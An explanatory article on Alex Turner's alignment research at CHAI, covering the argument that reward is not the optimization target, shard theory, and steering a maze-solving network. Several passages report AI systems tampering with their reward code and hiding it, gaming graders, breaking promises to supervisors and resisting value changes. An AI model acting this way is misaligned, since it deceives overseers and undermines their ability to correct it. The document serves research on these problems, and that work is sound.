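# Alex Turner at CHAI, 2022–2023: Shard Theory and Activation Steering

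## The CHAI postdoc and the argument that reward is not the optimization target

Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, works on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley; CHAI's *Our People* page lists him as a research fellow from 2022 to 2023. He joined Google DeepMind in November 2023 and announced his departure on 15 July 2026 in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. According to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026), he objected to a Pentagon deal that lacked restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

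In 2022 Turner argued, largely with the researcher Quintin Pope, that people misunderstand what reward does to a learner. The two also proposed that values consist of many situation-dependent influences, which they called shards. In the second part of the postdoc, in 2023, Turner turned to experiments, first on a network that solves mazes and then on the language model GPT-2-XL. He and his collaborators changed GPT-2-XL's output by adding "steering vectors" to its internal activity.

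Turner's argument about reward was partly a criticism of his own doctoral work. At Oregon State University he had built a mathematical theory of power-seeking, proving that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to avoid shutdown and keep its options open. In that work he treated reward as what the agent wants. By 2024 he regarded this as a confusion and wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the main paper.

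Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent's policy is a network that maps what the agent observes to probabilities over its actions. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and activations are the numbers it computes along the way. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to determine how to change the policy. Credit assignment determines which computations or actions grow stronger after a reward.

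### What a reward does to a policy

In July 2022 Turner published *Reward is not the optimization target* on LessWrong, an online forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place. That spring, Pope had asked him why neuroscientists, who know how the brain's reward circuitry works, don't "wirehead" themselves by stimulating it directly. Many writers on AI risk assumed that a capable learner would do something similar. A standard textbook encourages this assumption by defining reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner, who had a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, admitted that he had believed it too.

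He later separated three claims in the essay:

1. Reward is not an agent's goal by definition.
2. In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
3. Reinforcement learning will not produce agents that primarily seek the reward signal.

The third claim is a forecast, and a reader can accept the other two while rejecting it. To make it precise, Turner defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Such an agent need not represent reward explicitly. He did expect capable agents to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward.

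The case for the first claim rests on the arithmetic of learning. In REINFORCE, the simplest of the methods known as policy gradients, one step changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = α · R · ∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. The gradient ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of change in the weights that makes the action more likely, R is the reward, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

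Suppose a policy has two actions, each with a score of 0, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities of 0.50 each. The scores themselves are the adjustable weights, and α = 1. The agent tries the first action and gets R = 1. The gradient is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 for the first score and −0.50 for the second, so the new scores are 0.50 and −0.50. The probability of the first action becomes 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 0.88, a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.50, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 0.27.

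The reward enters this calculation once, as a multiplier. The policy takes the situation s as input but not R, and nothing in the step writes a description of reward or a liking for it into the network. This establishes the first claim but leaves the third open, because the formula strengthens whatever computation produced the action. If that computation predicted reward, it would be strengthened too.

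Turner's second claim is that a reward function works as a schedule of reinforcement rather than a measure of how good outcomes are. His best example is reward shaping, in which engineers add small rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning, even though they don't value the steps themselves.

People disagree about how new any of this was. Pope said he had never seen reward interpreted as a multiplier in the alignment literature before he worked out that interpretation himself. A researcher who had been at CHAI from 2017 to 2021 replied that colleagues there had programmed these algorithms from scratch and knew the interpretation well. In that researcher's view, people went wrong at a later step, when they inferred "this policy is optimal for X" from "this policy is optimized for X".

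### Pizza, trash and selection

Turner's forecast depended on the update rule and on a view about which computations are running when reward arrives. He illustrated this view with an example in which you go out with friends and eat a slice of pizza, and the taste triggers reward in your brain. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite: that the shop is nearby, that seeing friends will be fun, that a slice close to the mouth is for biting. Few of these thoughts are about reward. If you had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", that thought would have been strengthened too, and Turner accepted that a person who kept thinking this way would be on a path to caring about reward for its own sake.

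Turner complicated the example in a footnote, where he guessed that most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. He did not equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal, and said he did not know how the two relate. Still, the guess is hard to square with a definition of reward optimizer that depends on exactly this sort of choice.

In his second example, a human presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can, and each press triggers a learning update. The robot's network is processing trash, cans and arm movements at the time, so the update strengthens those computations. Turner saw no reason for the robot to seize the button after learning what it does, since no past update had strengthened any tendency to seek updates. He added that a robot that cares about clean rooms would foresee that pressing the button could change what it cares about, so it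 would leave the button alone.

Both steps hold only if the robot became interested in trash before it understood the button and did not press the button by accident early on, since one accidental press would make another more likely. To prevent such accidents, Turner proposed keeping the button out of reach until the robot can model the consequences of pressing it. Pope pointed out that the robot might still take control of the button to stop people from changing its values. This would be power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but it would still worry the person in charge of the button.

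A natural objection is that training selects for agents with high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answered that, by the same reasoning, evolution's selection for genetic fitness should have produced people who try to maximize their genetic fitness, which people generally do not do. He added that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours reward-seeking, goal-seeking and red-seeking alike.

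This shows that the selection argument is not a proof, but it leaves reward-seeking as plausible as its rivals. Reward-seeking also has an advantage over seeking red objects, because across a wide range of tasks the goals differ and the red objects disappear, but pursuing reward still tends to earn it. Turner noted in 2022 that training on varied tasks, such as mazes and sonnets, might reinforce reward-based thinking across many of them, but he thought it would equally favour agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

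### Which algorithms the argument covers

Convergence theorems seem to contradict Turner, because they state conditions under which a learning algorithm must arrive at the policy with the highest possible reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, estimates a value for every state of the world and repeatedly passes value backwards from each state to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the far side of the world carries a huge reward, that value eventually reaches the agent's present location and the agent sets off to get it. Turner replied that people can decline to try cocaine, and that the theorems do not apply to people because they do not explore everything. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. This reply is sound, but it shows only that the theorems do not guarantee a reward optimizer. It gives no reason to think that ordinary training,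 with incomplete exploration, avoids producing one.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, objected more strongly. He called the essay harmful and argued that its claims cover only a narrow and largely obsolete class of algorithms, which includes neither humans nor language models. His main example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which searches a tree of future moves. He argued that, given enough search, it converges on true wins and losses and will sacrifice pieces to secure a win. In his view, the network merely stores the results of search to save time. Turner disagreed, saying that the search relies mostly on the network's learned estimates of positions and that he would call reward the target only if the program relied mostly on searching on the reward signal directly.

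In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to "model-free" policy gradients, which adjust a policy without building an explicit model of the world. The restricted essay no longer covers AlphaZero. It still covers language models, because the usual algorithms for training them, such as PPO, are refinements of REINFORCE, and for that reason "obsolete" is the weak part of Gwern's criticism.

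His better argument applies inside the restricted class. In a toy example, only the left of two levers gives a reward. A simple network with no input, trained by REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right. A recurrent network, which has a memory, trained with the history of its own rewards as input, pulls the old lever perhaps five times after the move and then switches, even though its weights are frozen. A model-free algorithm has therefore produced a policy that tracks reward by itself. Getting reward and doing the task are the same thing in this example, so it cannot show whether the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. But it does show that one cannot infer a policy's goals from the algorithm that trained it, which counts against both the old assumption and Turner's forecast.

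The definitional claim has held up better. Olli Järviniemi, in a review posted under *Reward is not the optimization target*, ranked the essay among the best of its year for showing that reward-seeking has to be argued for and isn't true by definition. He withdrew the review, then reinstated it with a clarification that he considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely and that the essay's basic point is compatible with this. Turner reported that the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio had presented trained agents as maximizing reward by default in a talk, and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. Another commenter suspected that Bengio was talking about what training searches for and Turner about what the trained policy does.

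### Reward hacking and the revision of 2025

By 2025 language models were often cheating on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his argument. In December 2025 he answered that "reward hacking" refers to two different behaviours. One is reward optimization, where a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, such as by overwriting the code that computes it. The other is specification gaming, where a system scores well through an unintended solution, such as hardcoding the answers to a test. He argued that nearly everything observed so far was specification gaming, about which he had made no prediction in the 2022 essay. Järviniemi had classed the same sort of cheating, by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a real-life case of reward-seeking.

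A model's written reasoning does not settle who is right. Turner listed several possible explanations for a sentence like "to get higher reward, I should do X": loose wording for "doing well", imitation of text about AI, pursuit of reward as a means to some other end, and a real desire for reward.

Turner cited Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues, as direct evidence. They trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that it could game, beginning with flattery, and then gave it access to the code for its own reward. Turner wrote that the model altered that code in 8 of 33,000 trials and took this as support for his forecast, but Anthropic reported 45 cases in 32,768 trials. In seven of them, the model also edited the tests in a way that hid the change. Tampering was still very rare, as Turner said. But a comparison model without the training in gaming never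 tampered in 100,000 trials, so the training had produced some of the behaviour he didn't expect. The study also measures only tampering, and Turner acknowledged that an agent could choose its actions for the sake of reward without touching the reward code.

In one substantial retreat, Turner dropped an argument he had made in 2022. He had compared the thought "putting trash away will lead to reward" with the thought "putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue", and asked why an untrained agent would think either. But language models are trained on a lot of text about reward, and about AI systems that crave it, before reinforcement learning begins, so they can already have the first thought, and an update can then strengthen it. Turner said that he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously.

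He also stated what would prove him wrong. A published result must show a system that

- chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks;
- came to do so through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations to that effect; and
- tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

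The last condition is stricter than his own definition. An agent that cared only about its score, and earned it by giving an honest grader what the grader wanted, would be a reward optimizer but would not count against the prediction.

### Evidence from 2026

The most direct test so far is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI. A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores it, normally behaves just like one whose goal is to do what its developers intend. To distinguish these goals, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, trained the other on documents with the preferences swapped, and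 measured how far the copies' behaviour followed the grader's preference.

They did this at four points in a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, while its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

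| Point in o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

This is evidence against the spirit of Turner's third claim. Late in training, the policy's behaviour depended heavily on its beliefs about what earns reward. The study also cites Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which pushing activations away from the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The update rule does not require a policy to represent the reward process, but large language models evidently represent and use it.

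The results still don't meet Turner's criteria. In the promise test, the grader rewarded finishing the task, so pursuing reward didn't conflict with doing the task, and the coding styles didn't affect whether the code worked. A case closer to his definition is one where a user asks for an odd number and the model gives an even one after seeing that a grader rewards even numbers. On evaluations designed to elicit this kind of behaviour, o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42% of transcripts, well below 70%. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that values approval in itself from one that wants it for another purpose, and they caution that the trend comes from a single training run and was weaker on some tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, adds that wanting reward on the current task is one of several similar motives that are about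 equally plausible.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents also interfered with their own evaluation. This is closer to Turner's last condition than hardcoding test answers is, but the incident alone does not show whether the agents valued the score.

Turner's own account helps explain why reward-seeking would grow during training. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a simulated policy learns by GRPO, a policy-gradient method common in language-model training. Traits that correlate with reward become more frequent even though the reward function does not include them, but a trait that no action displays cannot spread. Reward-seeking can therefore spread in a language model that already has some tendency towards it, unlike the trash robot in Turner's 2022 example, which had none to reinforce. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to strengthen the tendency, because a model that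 works out what its grader rewards can score highly on very different tasks. Turner considered much the same possibility in 2022, when he wrote about a broad curriculum, but thought such training would favour doing the rewarded activities just as strongly as seeking reward.

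## Shard theory: how reinforcement could build values

If reward does not become a learner's goal, something else must explain how the learner comes to want anything. Turner and Pope looked for the explanation in people, because human learning is the only known learning process that produces human values. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set out their answer in *Shard Theory*, twelve essays on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI risk. Pope and Turner published the central essay in September 2022.

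CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) defines a shard of value as a set of influences on decisions that similar past rewards have built up and that become active in similar situations. It gives friendship as an example. Seeing a friend smile triggers reward in a person's brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more readily in similar situations, and together they make up a friendship shard.

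### From reflex to plan

Pope and Turner start from three assumptions about the brain:

1. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out locally random. Genes may settle its large-scale layout, but not most of the connections between neighbouring neurons.
2. The brain learns by predicting. It constantly guesses what it will sense and think next and adjusts when the guess is wrong, which builds a model of the world.
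3. The brain learns by reinforcement. Fairly simple reward circuits, which genes do specify, strengthen the thoughts that led to reward.

To show how these could produce a value, they imagine a reward circuit that fires when a hungry baby tastes sugar. The baby happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sip from it. The reward strengthens whatever computations produced the movement, and after some repetition the baby reflexively reaches for a juice pouch when it is in the middle of her visual field. She can't yet go after juice she doesn't see.

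Meanwhile, the baby has been learning a world model through prediction, and it comes to represent juice as being behind her. She happens to turn round, sees the pouch, and grabs it by the same reflex as before. Reward now strengthens the turn as well as the grab, in situations where her model places juice behind her. Many such episodes connect the concept of juice to a growing collection of behaviours that obtain it, called the juice shard.

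Planning develops last. The baby has already learned to predict what her movements will do, so a rule like "if this movement will bring juice into view, make it" requires little more. By now she also has other shards, perhaps one for being near friendly adults, and if she kept turning back and forth between the adult and the juice, she would reach neither. Pope and Turner describe the shards as "bidding" for plans. When the juice shard is active, it raises the probability of plans that her world model predicts will end in drinking juice, and may lower the probability of others. "Bidding" is a metaphor, and the essay does not specify how the brain combines the bids into one plan.

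The juice shard is supposed to favour juice over direct stimulation of the reward circuit because the baby's rewarded decisions involved juice pouches, and she knows nothing about the circuit. Turner's trash robot leaves its button alone for the same reason. If the baby grows up and learns that a wire in her brain could set off the circuit, her world model also predicts that she would drink less juice afterwards, so the juice shard bids against using the wire.

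The argument is weaker if the baby also expects a sweet taste just before she sips, because reward would strengthen that computation too. She could then grow up valuing sweetness, which is much closer to the reward circuit than juice is, and treat juice as one way to get it. Like the argument about the robot's button, this one applies only to those who have never stimulated their reward circuit directly. In experiments in the 1950s, rats that could stimulate their own reward pathways pressed a lever to exhaustion and ignored food and water.

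### Explanation and prediction

Pope and Turner applied the theory to behaviour that looks inconsistent if people pursue one fixed goal. Many people would ruin an expensive suit to save a child drowning in front of them but give nothing to save children abroad. On the shard account, most of the reinforcement for helping happened when the person in need was nearby, so distant need activates the same shards only weakly. Turner's milder example was that people care more about a friend when they can see him, because they mostly learned to care about him in his presence.

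The essay explains Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the same way. Milgram had participants give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In the standard version, about 65% continued to the maximum. The figure fell to 40% when the victim sat in the same room, and to about 20% when the experimenter gave orders by telephone. Seeing the victim would activate shards against hurting people, and the experimenter's absence would make shards for deferring to authority less active.

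Projection bias is the tendency to choose for one's future self as if present appetites will last. A hungry person choosing a snack for a later day is more likely to pick a candy bar than someone who has just eaten. The usual explanation is that people mispredict their future tastes. Pope and Turner think many people predict them well, but present hunger determines which shards influence the choice. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by asking participants to forecast their cravings as well as choose a snack. If hungry and full people made the same forecasts but different choices, that would favour Pope and Turner's explanation.

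The other examples explain results that psychologists already knew, and rival accounts also fit those results. For instance, evolution might have shaped people to help those nearby because our ancestors could rarely help anyone else.

To show that the theory does not explain everything, Pope and Turner considered the claim that people become timid among tall sunflowers. Nothing in most people's past would have reinforced timidity near sunflowers, so no such shard should exist. But nobody believed the claim, and if it had been true, a shard theorist could have suggested a history that explained it, such as childhood scoldings in a garden.

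When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, the respondent said that the theory's assumptions were the part most open to falsification. The theory would fail if the brain did not learn by reinforcement, and it would explain little if evolution had built most of the mind as specialized modules. The respondent conceded that the theory does not exclude "wide swaths of values or actions", since a suitable reinforcement history could produce almost any of them. A specific prediction therefore requires a record of what reinforced the learner. Nobody has such a record for a person, but researchers can have one for an artificial network, which makes Turner's later maze experiments a fairer test than these examples.

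### What genes can specify

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argued from the first assumption that genes cannot specify a brain circuit that detects thoughts about death and makes them frightening, because the concept of death has no predictable location in the brain. He compared this to the problem facing engineers who want an AI to value trees. Before training, they cannot write a program that looks inside the network and counts the trees it represents, because they don't know where or how the network will store the concept. Turner applied the same argument to thoughts about family, sunk costs, social status and cheating on a partner.

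Genes can, however, wire circuits to the senses, because sensory nerve cells have predictable locations. Turner had no objection to the idea of an inborn detector for cute faces that takes input from the retina and triggers reward.

He also considered whether learned concepts might settle in roughly the same place in everyone, and cited people blind from birth as evidence against this. Their brains divide up the cortex very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it, yet blind people care about others. He did not rule out other mechanisms, and put the chance that genes access several interesting mental events at 8%, later lowering it to 3%.

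Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in October 2022 that shard theory revives the "blank slate", the view that experience accounts for nearly all of human psychology. He cited a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and over 14 million pairs of twins. On average, genetic differences accounted for 49% of the variation between people, and growing up in the same family usually had a negligible effect. Miller put the genetic share for political values at about 40%.

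Commenters had already raised heritability with Turner. He answered that mathematical ability is heritable too, though genes probably do not hard-code it. Genes might instead affect how fast certain brain regions learn or how neurons first connect. He also saw no reason reward circuits could not differ between people or change with age.

This answers the objection that heritability refutes the theory. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic variation, regardless of how genes lead to those differences. The small effect of family is harder for the theory to explain, because children in one home share much of the experience that is supposed to build their values. A shard theorist can reply that siblings with different reward circuits learn different things from the same home. But then genes explain much of what the theory had attributed to experience,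 and one sympathetic commenter concluded that the theory needs to explain how they do so.

In a later review, alignment researcher Jan Kulveit found a more direct gap in Turner's essay. Circuits for controlling the body evolved long before the cortex, which learns partly by predicting their signals. As the cortex forms concepts, they therefore become tied to the older circuits. Merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off bodily fear, although no gene encodes the concept of a weapon. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the mechanism applies to abstract concepts.

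Pope and Turner's own theory needs to explain how the brain rewards or penalizes things the senses don't detect directly. They admitted that they did not understand how embarrassment over a drunken text message triggers a penalty in the brain. The desire for juice is easy to explain because the tongue detects sugar, but most of the values that matter for alignment have no comparable sensory signal.

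### Strong shards instead of one perfect goal

In an interview with Pope, the podcast AXRP (2023) introduced shard theory as a perspective on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. If the similarity holds, an AI will have many goals that depend on the situation, as people do. Much of the earlier work on alignment sought a single goal specified well enough that a powerful optimizer could pursue it safely. Turner thought it might be enough for an AI to have strong shards for human welfare among its other shards.

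Turner worked through an example in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had posed the problem of building an AI that maximizes the amount of diamond in the universe, a goal that avoids the complexity of human values. Turner took on an easier task, describing how to train an AI that makes a lot of diamonds, whatever else it does, even if it kills everyone. He used reinforcement learning in his story because he was most comfortable thinking about it, though he considered language modelling a likelier route to human-level AI.

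The network first learns to predict a large dataset and to imitate people, some of whom walk towards diamonds. This should give it a concept of diamond before it receives any reward. A policy-gradient algorithm then rewards it for approaching diamonds and penalizes it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. Ideally, "diamond" is the only concept in the network that separates the rewarded approaches from the penalized ones, so the updates should build a tendency that depends on it. Turner wanted this to happen early, while the network knows nothing about its training and so cannot behave well merely to protect other goals.

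The tasks then get harder, from walking across a room to chess and difficult mazes, with a diamond at the end of each. Every task strengthens the diamond shard, while only some strengthen shards for chess or mazes. The trainers also offer gambles. Choosing two diamonds for certain brings a negative reward and choosing a 50% chance of five brings a positive one, which pushes the AI towards wanting more diamonds on average.

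Eventually the AI understands its own training and foresees that a change in its values would mean fewer diamonds, so it prevents the change. It also notices that its shards conflict. A shard that favours looking at nearby diamonds might make it miss a brief chance to acquire 100 distant ones, when it could have collected those first and looked afterwards. The shards settle on a common policy that serves each better, which Turner called a "values handshake". By this time the AI also has shards for power, games, reward and, weakly, human approval, but the diamond shard is strong enough that the AI makes a great many diamonds.

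Turner listed ways the story could fail. The diamond concept or the diamond shard might not form, or the shard might not survive as the AI learned more about itself. For example, an AI that thought it was a robot might discover that it runs on a server farm, and it is unclear what a desire to be near diamonds would then mean.

Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, doubted nearly every step of the proposal. He thought training focused on diamonds would produce a robot too stupid to matter, while training that demanded thought would reward goals related to thinking, such as using memory efficiently. He expected any diamond goal to come with others about glitter or cut stones. His main objection was that a strong desire may not survive reflection. A person may loudly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slight unease about it, but careful thought could still favour the unease. Soares saw no reason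 why an AI's conflicts should resolve in favour of diamonds. He added that MIRI had posed the problem to learn how to aim a mind at a target reliably, which the proposal would not teach even if it worked.

Turner replied that his curriculum did demand thought and that he expected other shards to form alongside the diamond shard. He also argued that an AI choosing mainly by the number of diamonds would not adopt values that produced none. He thought a pure maximizer was the wrong goal. He granted that even a strong shard would not survive unless it was active while the AI reflected, and he called Soares's worry about reflection "live and legit".

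Turner's reply works if a strong diamond shard exists and takes part in the handshake, but Soares doubted that, and the exchange didn't settle it. One commenter pointed out that the story relies throughout on early learning shaping what the network learns later, an effect that might shrink as networks grow. Extending the argument from diamonds to people is harder still, because a share of the future devoted to diamonds produces diamonds, while an AI that values human welfare and also seeks power could do great harm even if both shards survived the handshake.

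### How much of it was new

Kulveit thought most of the theory's claims were true or approximately true, but almost none of the true ones were original. Most had already appeared in work on predictive processing, which treats the brain as a prediction machine, and on models of the mind as several agents. The new claims, such as the one about the genome, seemed confused to him, and he thought the new vocabulary made the older research harder to find. But he credited the theory with bringing these ideas to the alignment community and getting some people at AI companies to think about the structure of human values.

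Shard theory can closely resemble older work. One reader compared it with an account of the lamprey, a primitive fish. Regions of the lamprey's brain each specialize in an action, such as fleeing or tracking prey, and send "bids" to a structure called the striatum, which lets the strongest bid control the muscles. The reader took this as independent support for shard theory. The account does support the idea that specialized influences compete, but it does not bear on the point most important to Turner's argument, which is whether human shards attach to juice rather than to reward.

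Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, denied that shard theory was a theory. He saw it as a restatement of a common assumption in machine learning, that networks are collections of heuristics. Turner answered that people who say this usually have shallow statistical rules in mind, whereas he and Pope meant interlocking heuristics from which intelligence develops. The two views do differ, but the 2022 essays describe this development in stories rather than equations. The simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking* has since formalized one part of the theory, the spread of traits that happen to accompany reward, but not the bargaining between shards.

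A critique from June 2024 compared the theory with research on human learning and found it too narrow. Conditioning, in which reward strengthens a response, is only one kind of learning. People also imitate others and believe what they hear, and the critique suggested that most of the concepts behind their long-term plans come from these sources. It also stressed top-down control. For example, someone reaching for a juice box may stop when they remember that it belongs to a colleague. Shard theory can describe this as a considerate shard outbidding the juice shard, but it does not explain how being told something can create a shard without a relevant reward. The critique also argued that a dog raised like a human would still have a dog's values, so brain structure must matter more than the theory allows.

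By then Turner had long since moved to experiments, partly because he was tired of arguing on LessWrong and partly because the researcher Andrew Critch had advised him to do something others could not and then explain how the theory had helped. In October 2024 he wrote that shard theory was "broadly correct" but that he and Pope had never got far into its interesting parts, because explaining the first intuitions took more work than they expected. He wished he had stated its claims as separate propositions, which would have made them easier to criticize, and had called it the "shard frame" instead of a theory. He still thought it could be formalized and hoped to supervise work on that. He thought the idea fit chatbots less naturally than agents, because it was harder to say what shards a model like Gemini Pro would have than to identify them in a person or a maze-solving network.

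## The maze network: finding and changing an agent's goals

Turner moved to experiments at the end of 2022 because AI was advancing quickly and he wanted to make a concrete difference. He also wanted to make shard theory more precise. Claims about a person's "motivations" are hard to check, but researchers can look for the computations behind a small artificial network's motivations.

The work began in MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. Turner proposed and supervised the project and suggested its main interventions. Two of his mentees did much of the rest. Ulisse Mini built tools for editing mazes and displaying the network's behaviour, and Peli Grietzer ran the statistics. Monte MacDiarmid wrote code for changing the network's activations. Mrinank Sharma and Austin Meek later helped turn the results into a paper, most of which Sharma drafted.

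### The network and the forecasts

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to study goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The network controls a mouse in a maze. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The network has no memory. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and gives a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put.

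In training, the mouse started at the bottom left and the cheese lay somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. Reaching the cheese gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode. By the end of training, the mouse reached it almost every time. When the cheese was elsewhere in the maze, though, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

Turner argued that the maze network doesn't fit a common explanation of such failures, which is that several goals would earn full reward in training and the network learns the wrong one. The cheese could be in any open square of the 5×5 block, so a mouse that only went to the corner would often have missed it. He concluded that the network had learned several goals, each active in different situations. However, a single rule would also have earned full reward: go towards the top right until cheese is near, then go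 to the cheese.

Before publishing any results, Turner asked readers for forecasts, and his team recorded their own. One reader gave a 60% chance that the network had several goals activated by context, 10% that it had a single objective it planned for, and 30% that it had something stranger. The reader also correctly expected the mouse to pursue cheese less often the further it was from the top right. These forecasts agreed with shard theory, but the reader had reached them by thinking about how image filters might steer the mouse, so others could expect the same behaviour without accepting the theory.

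### When the mouse went for the cheese

In some mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse's route doesn't show which one it is pursuing. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues therefore studied mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region.

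The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features, used three distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese and was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance grew.

| Distance | Accuracy without it |
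|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right corner, in a straight line | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps along the path | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 81.7% |

The surprising factor is the straight-line distance to the cheese. Suppose the cheese is ten steps from the decision square in two mazes. In one it is at the end of a straight corridor, and in the other the path doubles back, so the cheese is only two squares away behind a wall. The regression predicts that the mouse is more likely to go for the cheese in the second maze. An agent that simply preferred earlier rewards to later ones would treat the two mazes alike, because the walk is equally long in both.

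Turner had predicted this effect from shard theory before the project began. In training, the moves that led to cheese earned reward mostly when the cheese was close in the image. Cheese that looks close should therefore activate the cheese shard more strongly, however long the path is.

The evidence for this effect is weak. Straight-line distance and path distance have a correlation of 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, and in four of them the effect vanished or reversed. Turner later said he should not have made the effect a headline result.

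The cheese's distance from the corner matters much more. In one maze the mouse detoured four squares for cheese on the right-hand side, but in another it would not detour two squares for cheese near its starting point. One would expect this from the training history. But Grietzer and Turner acknowledged that a single fixed goal might also explain it, if the mouse valued being near the corner, placed a constant value on cheese and discounted the future. They doubted that such a model would hold up under detailed testing, but they had not tested it.

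### Finding and moving the cheese signal

One layer about halfway through the network produces 128 "channels". Each is a 16×16 grid of activations laid out like a coarse map of the maze, so the layer has 32,768 activations. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less likely to seek cheese. He and Turner inspected the other channels and found ten more that tracked the cheese when they moved it around.

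Mini and colleagues tested whether these eleven channels carry only the cheese's location by replacing their activations with those from another maze, and did this in 200 mazes. The swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry the cheese's location, but they must also carry something else, because otherwise the swap would have changed nothing when the cheese was in the same place.

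A second test measured the swap's average effect on action probabilities across all squares of 30 mazes. For the eleven cheese channels, the probabilities changed by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26% when its location was random. For eleven other channels, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%. Randomizing the cheese location thus increased the effect only for the channels that were supposed to track it, though by less than Turner would have expected.

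He then guessed that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse, and was so eager to test this that he forgot to record a forecast. He set a single activation to +5.5, about nine times the value that cheese normally produces. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this control, the researchers took the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path from the start to each square. For a path of n steps, this is the nth root of the product of the probabilities. For example, steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of about 0.71. The researchers didn't use the product alone because it would make distant squares look hard to reach simply because their paths are longer.

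On 13×13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing only channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all squares. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels raised the average to 0.695. These figures are not success rates. A mouse with a 0.65 probability of moving correctly at each of ten steps would follow the direct path without a mistake only about 1% of the time, although it could still make mistakes and arrive later.

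The edits were least able to steer the mouse to places far from the route between the start and the top-right corner. Turner's rough guess was that editing eleven activations would send the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

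### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

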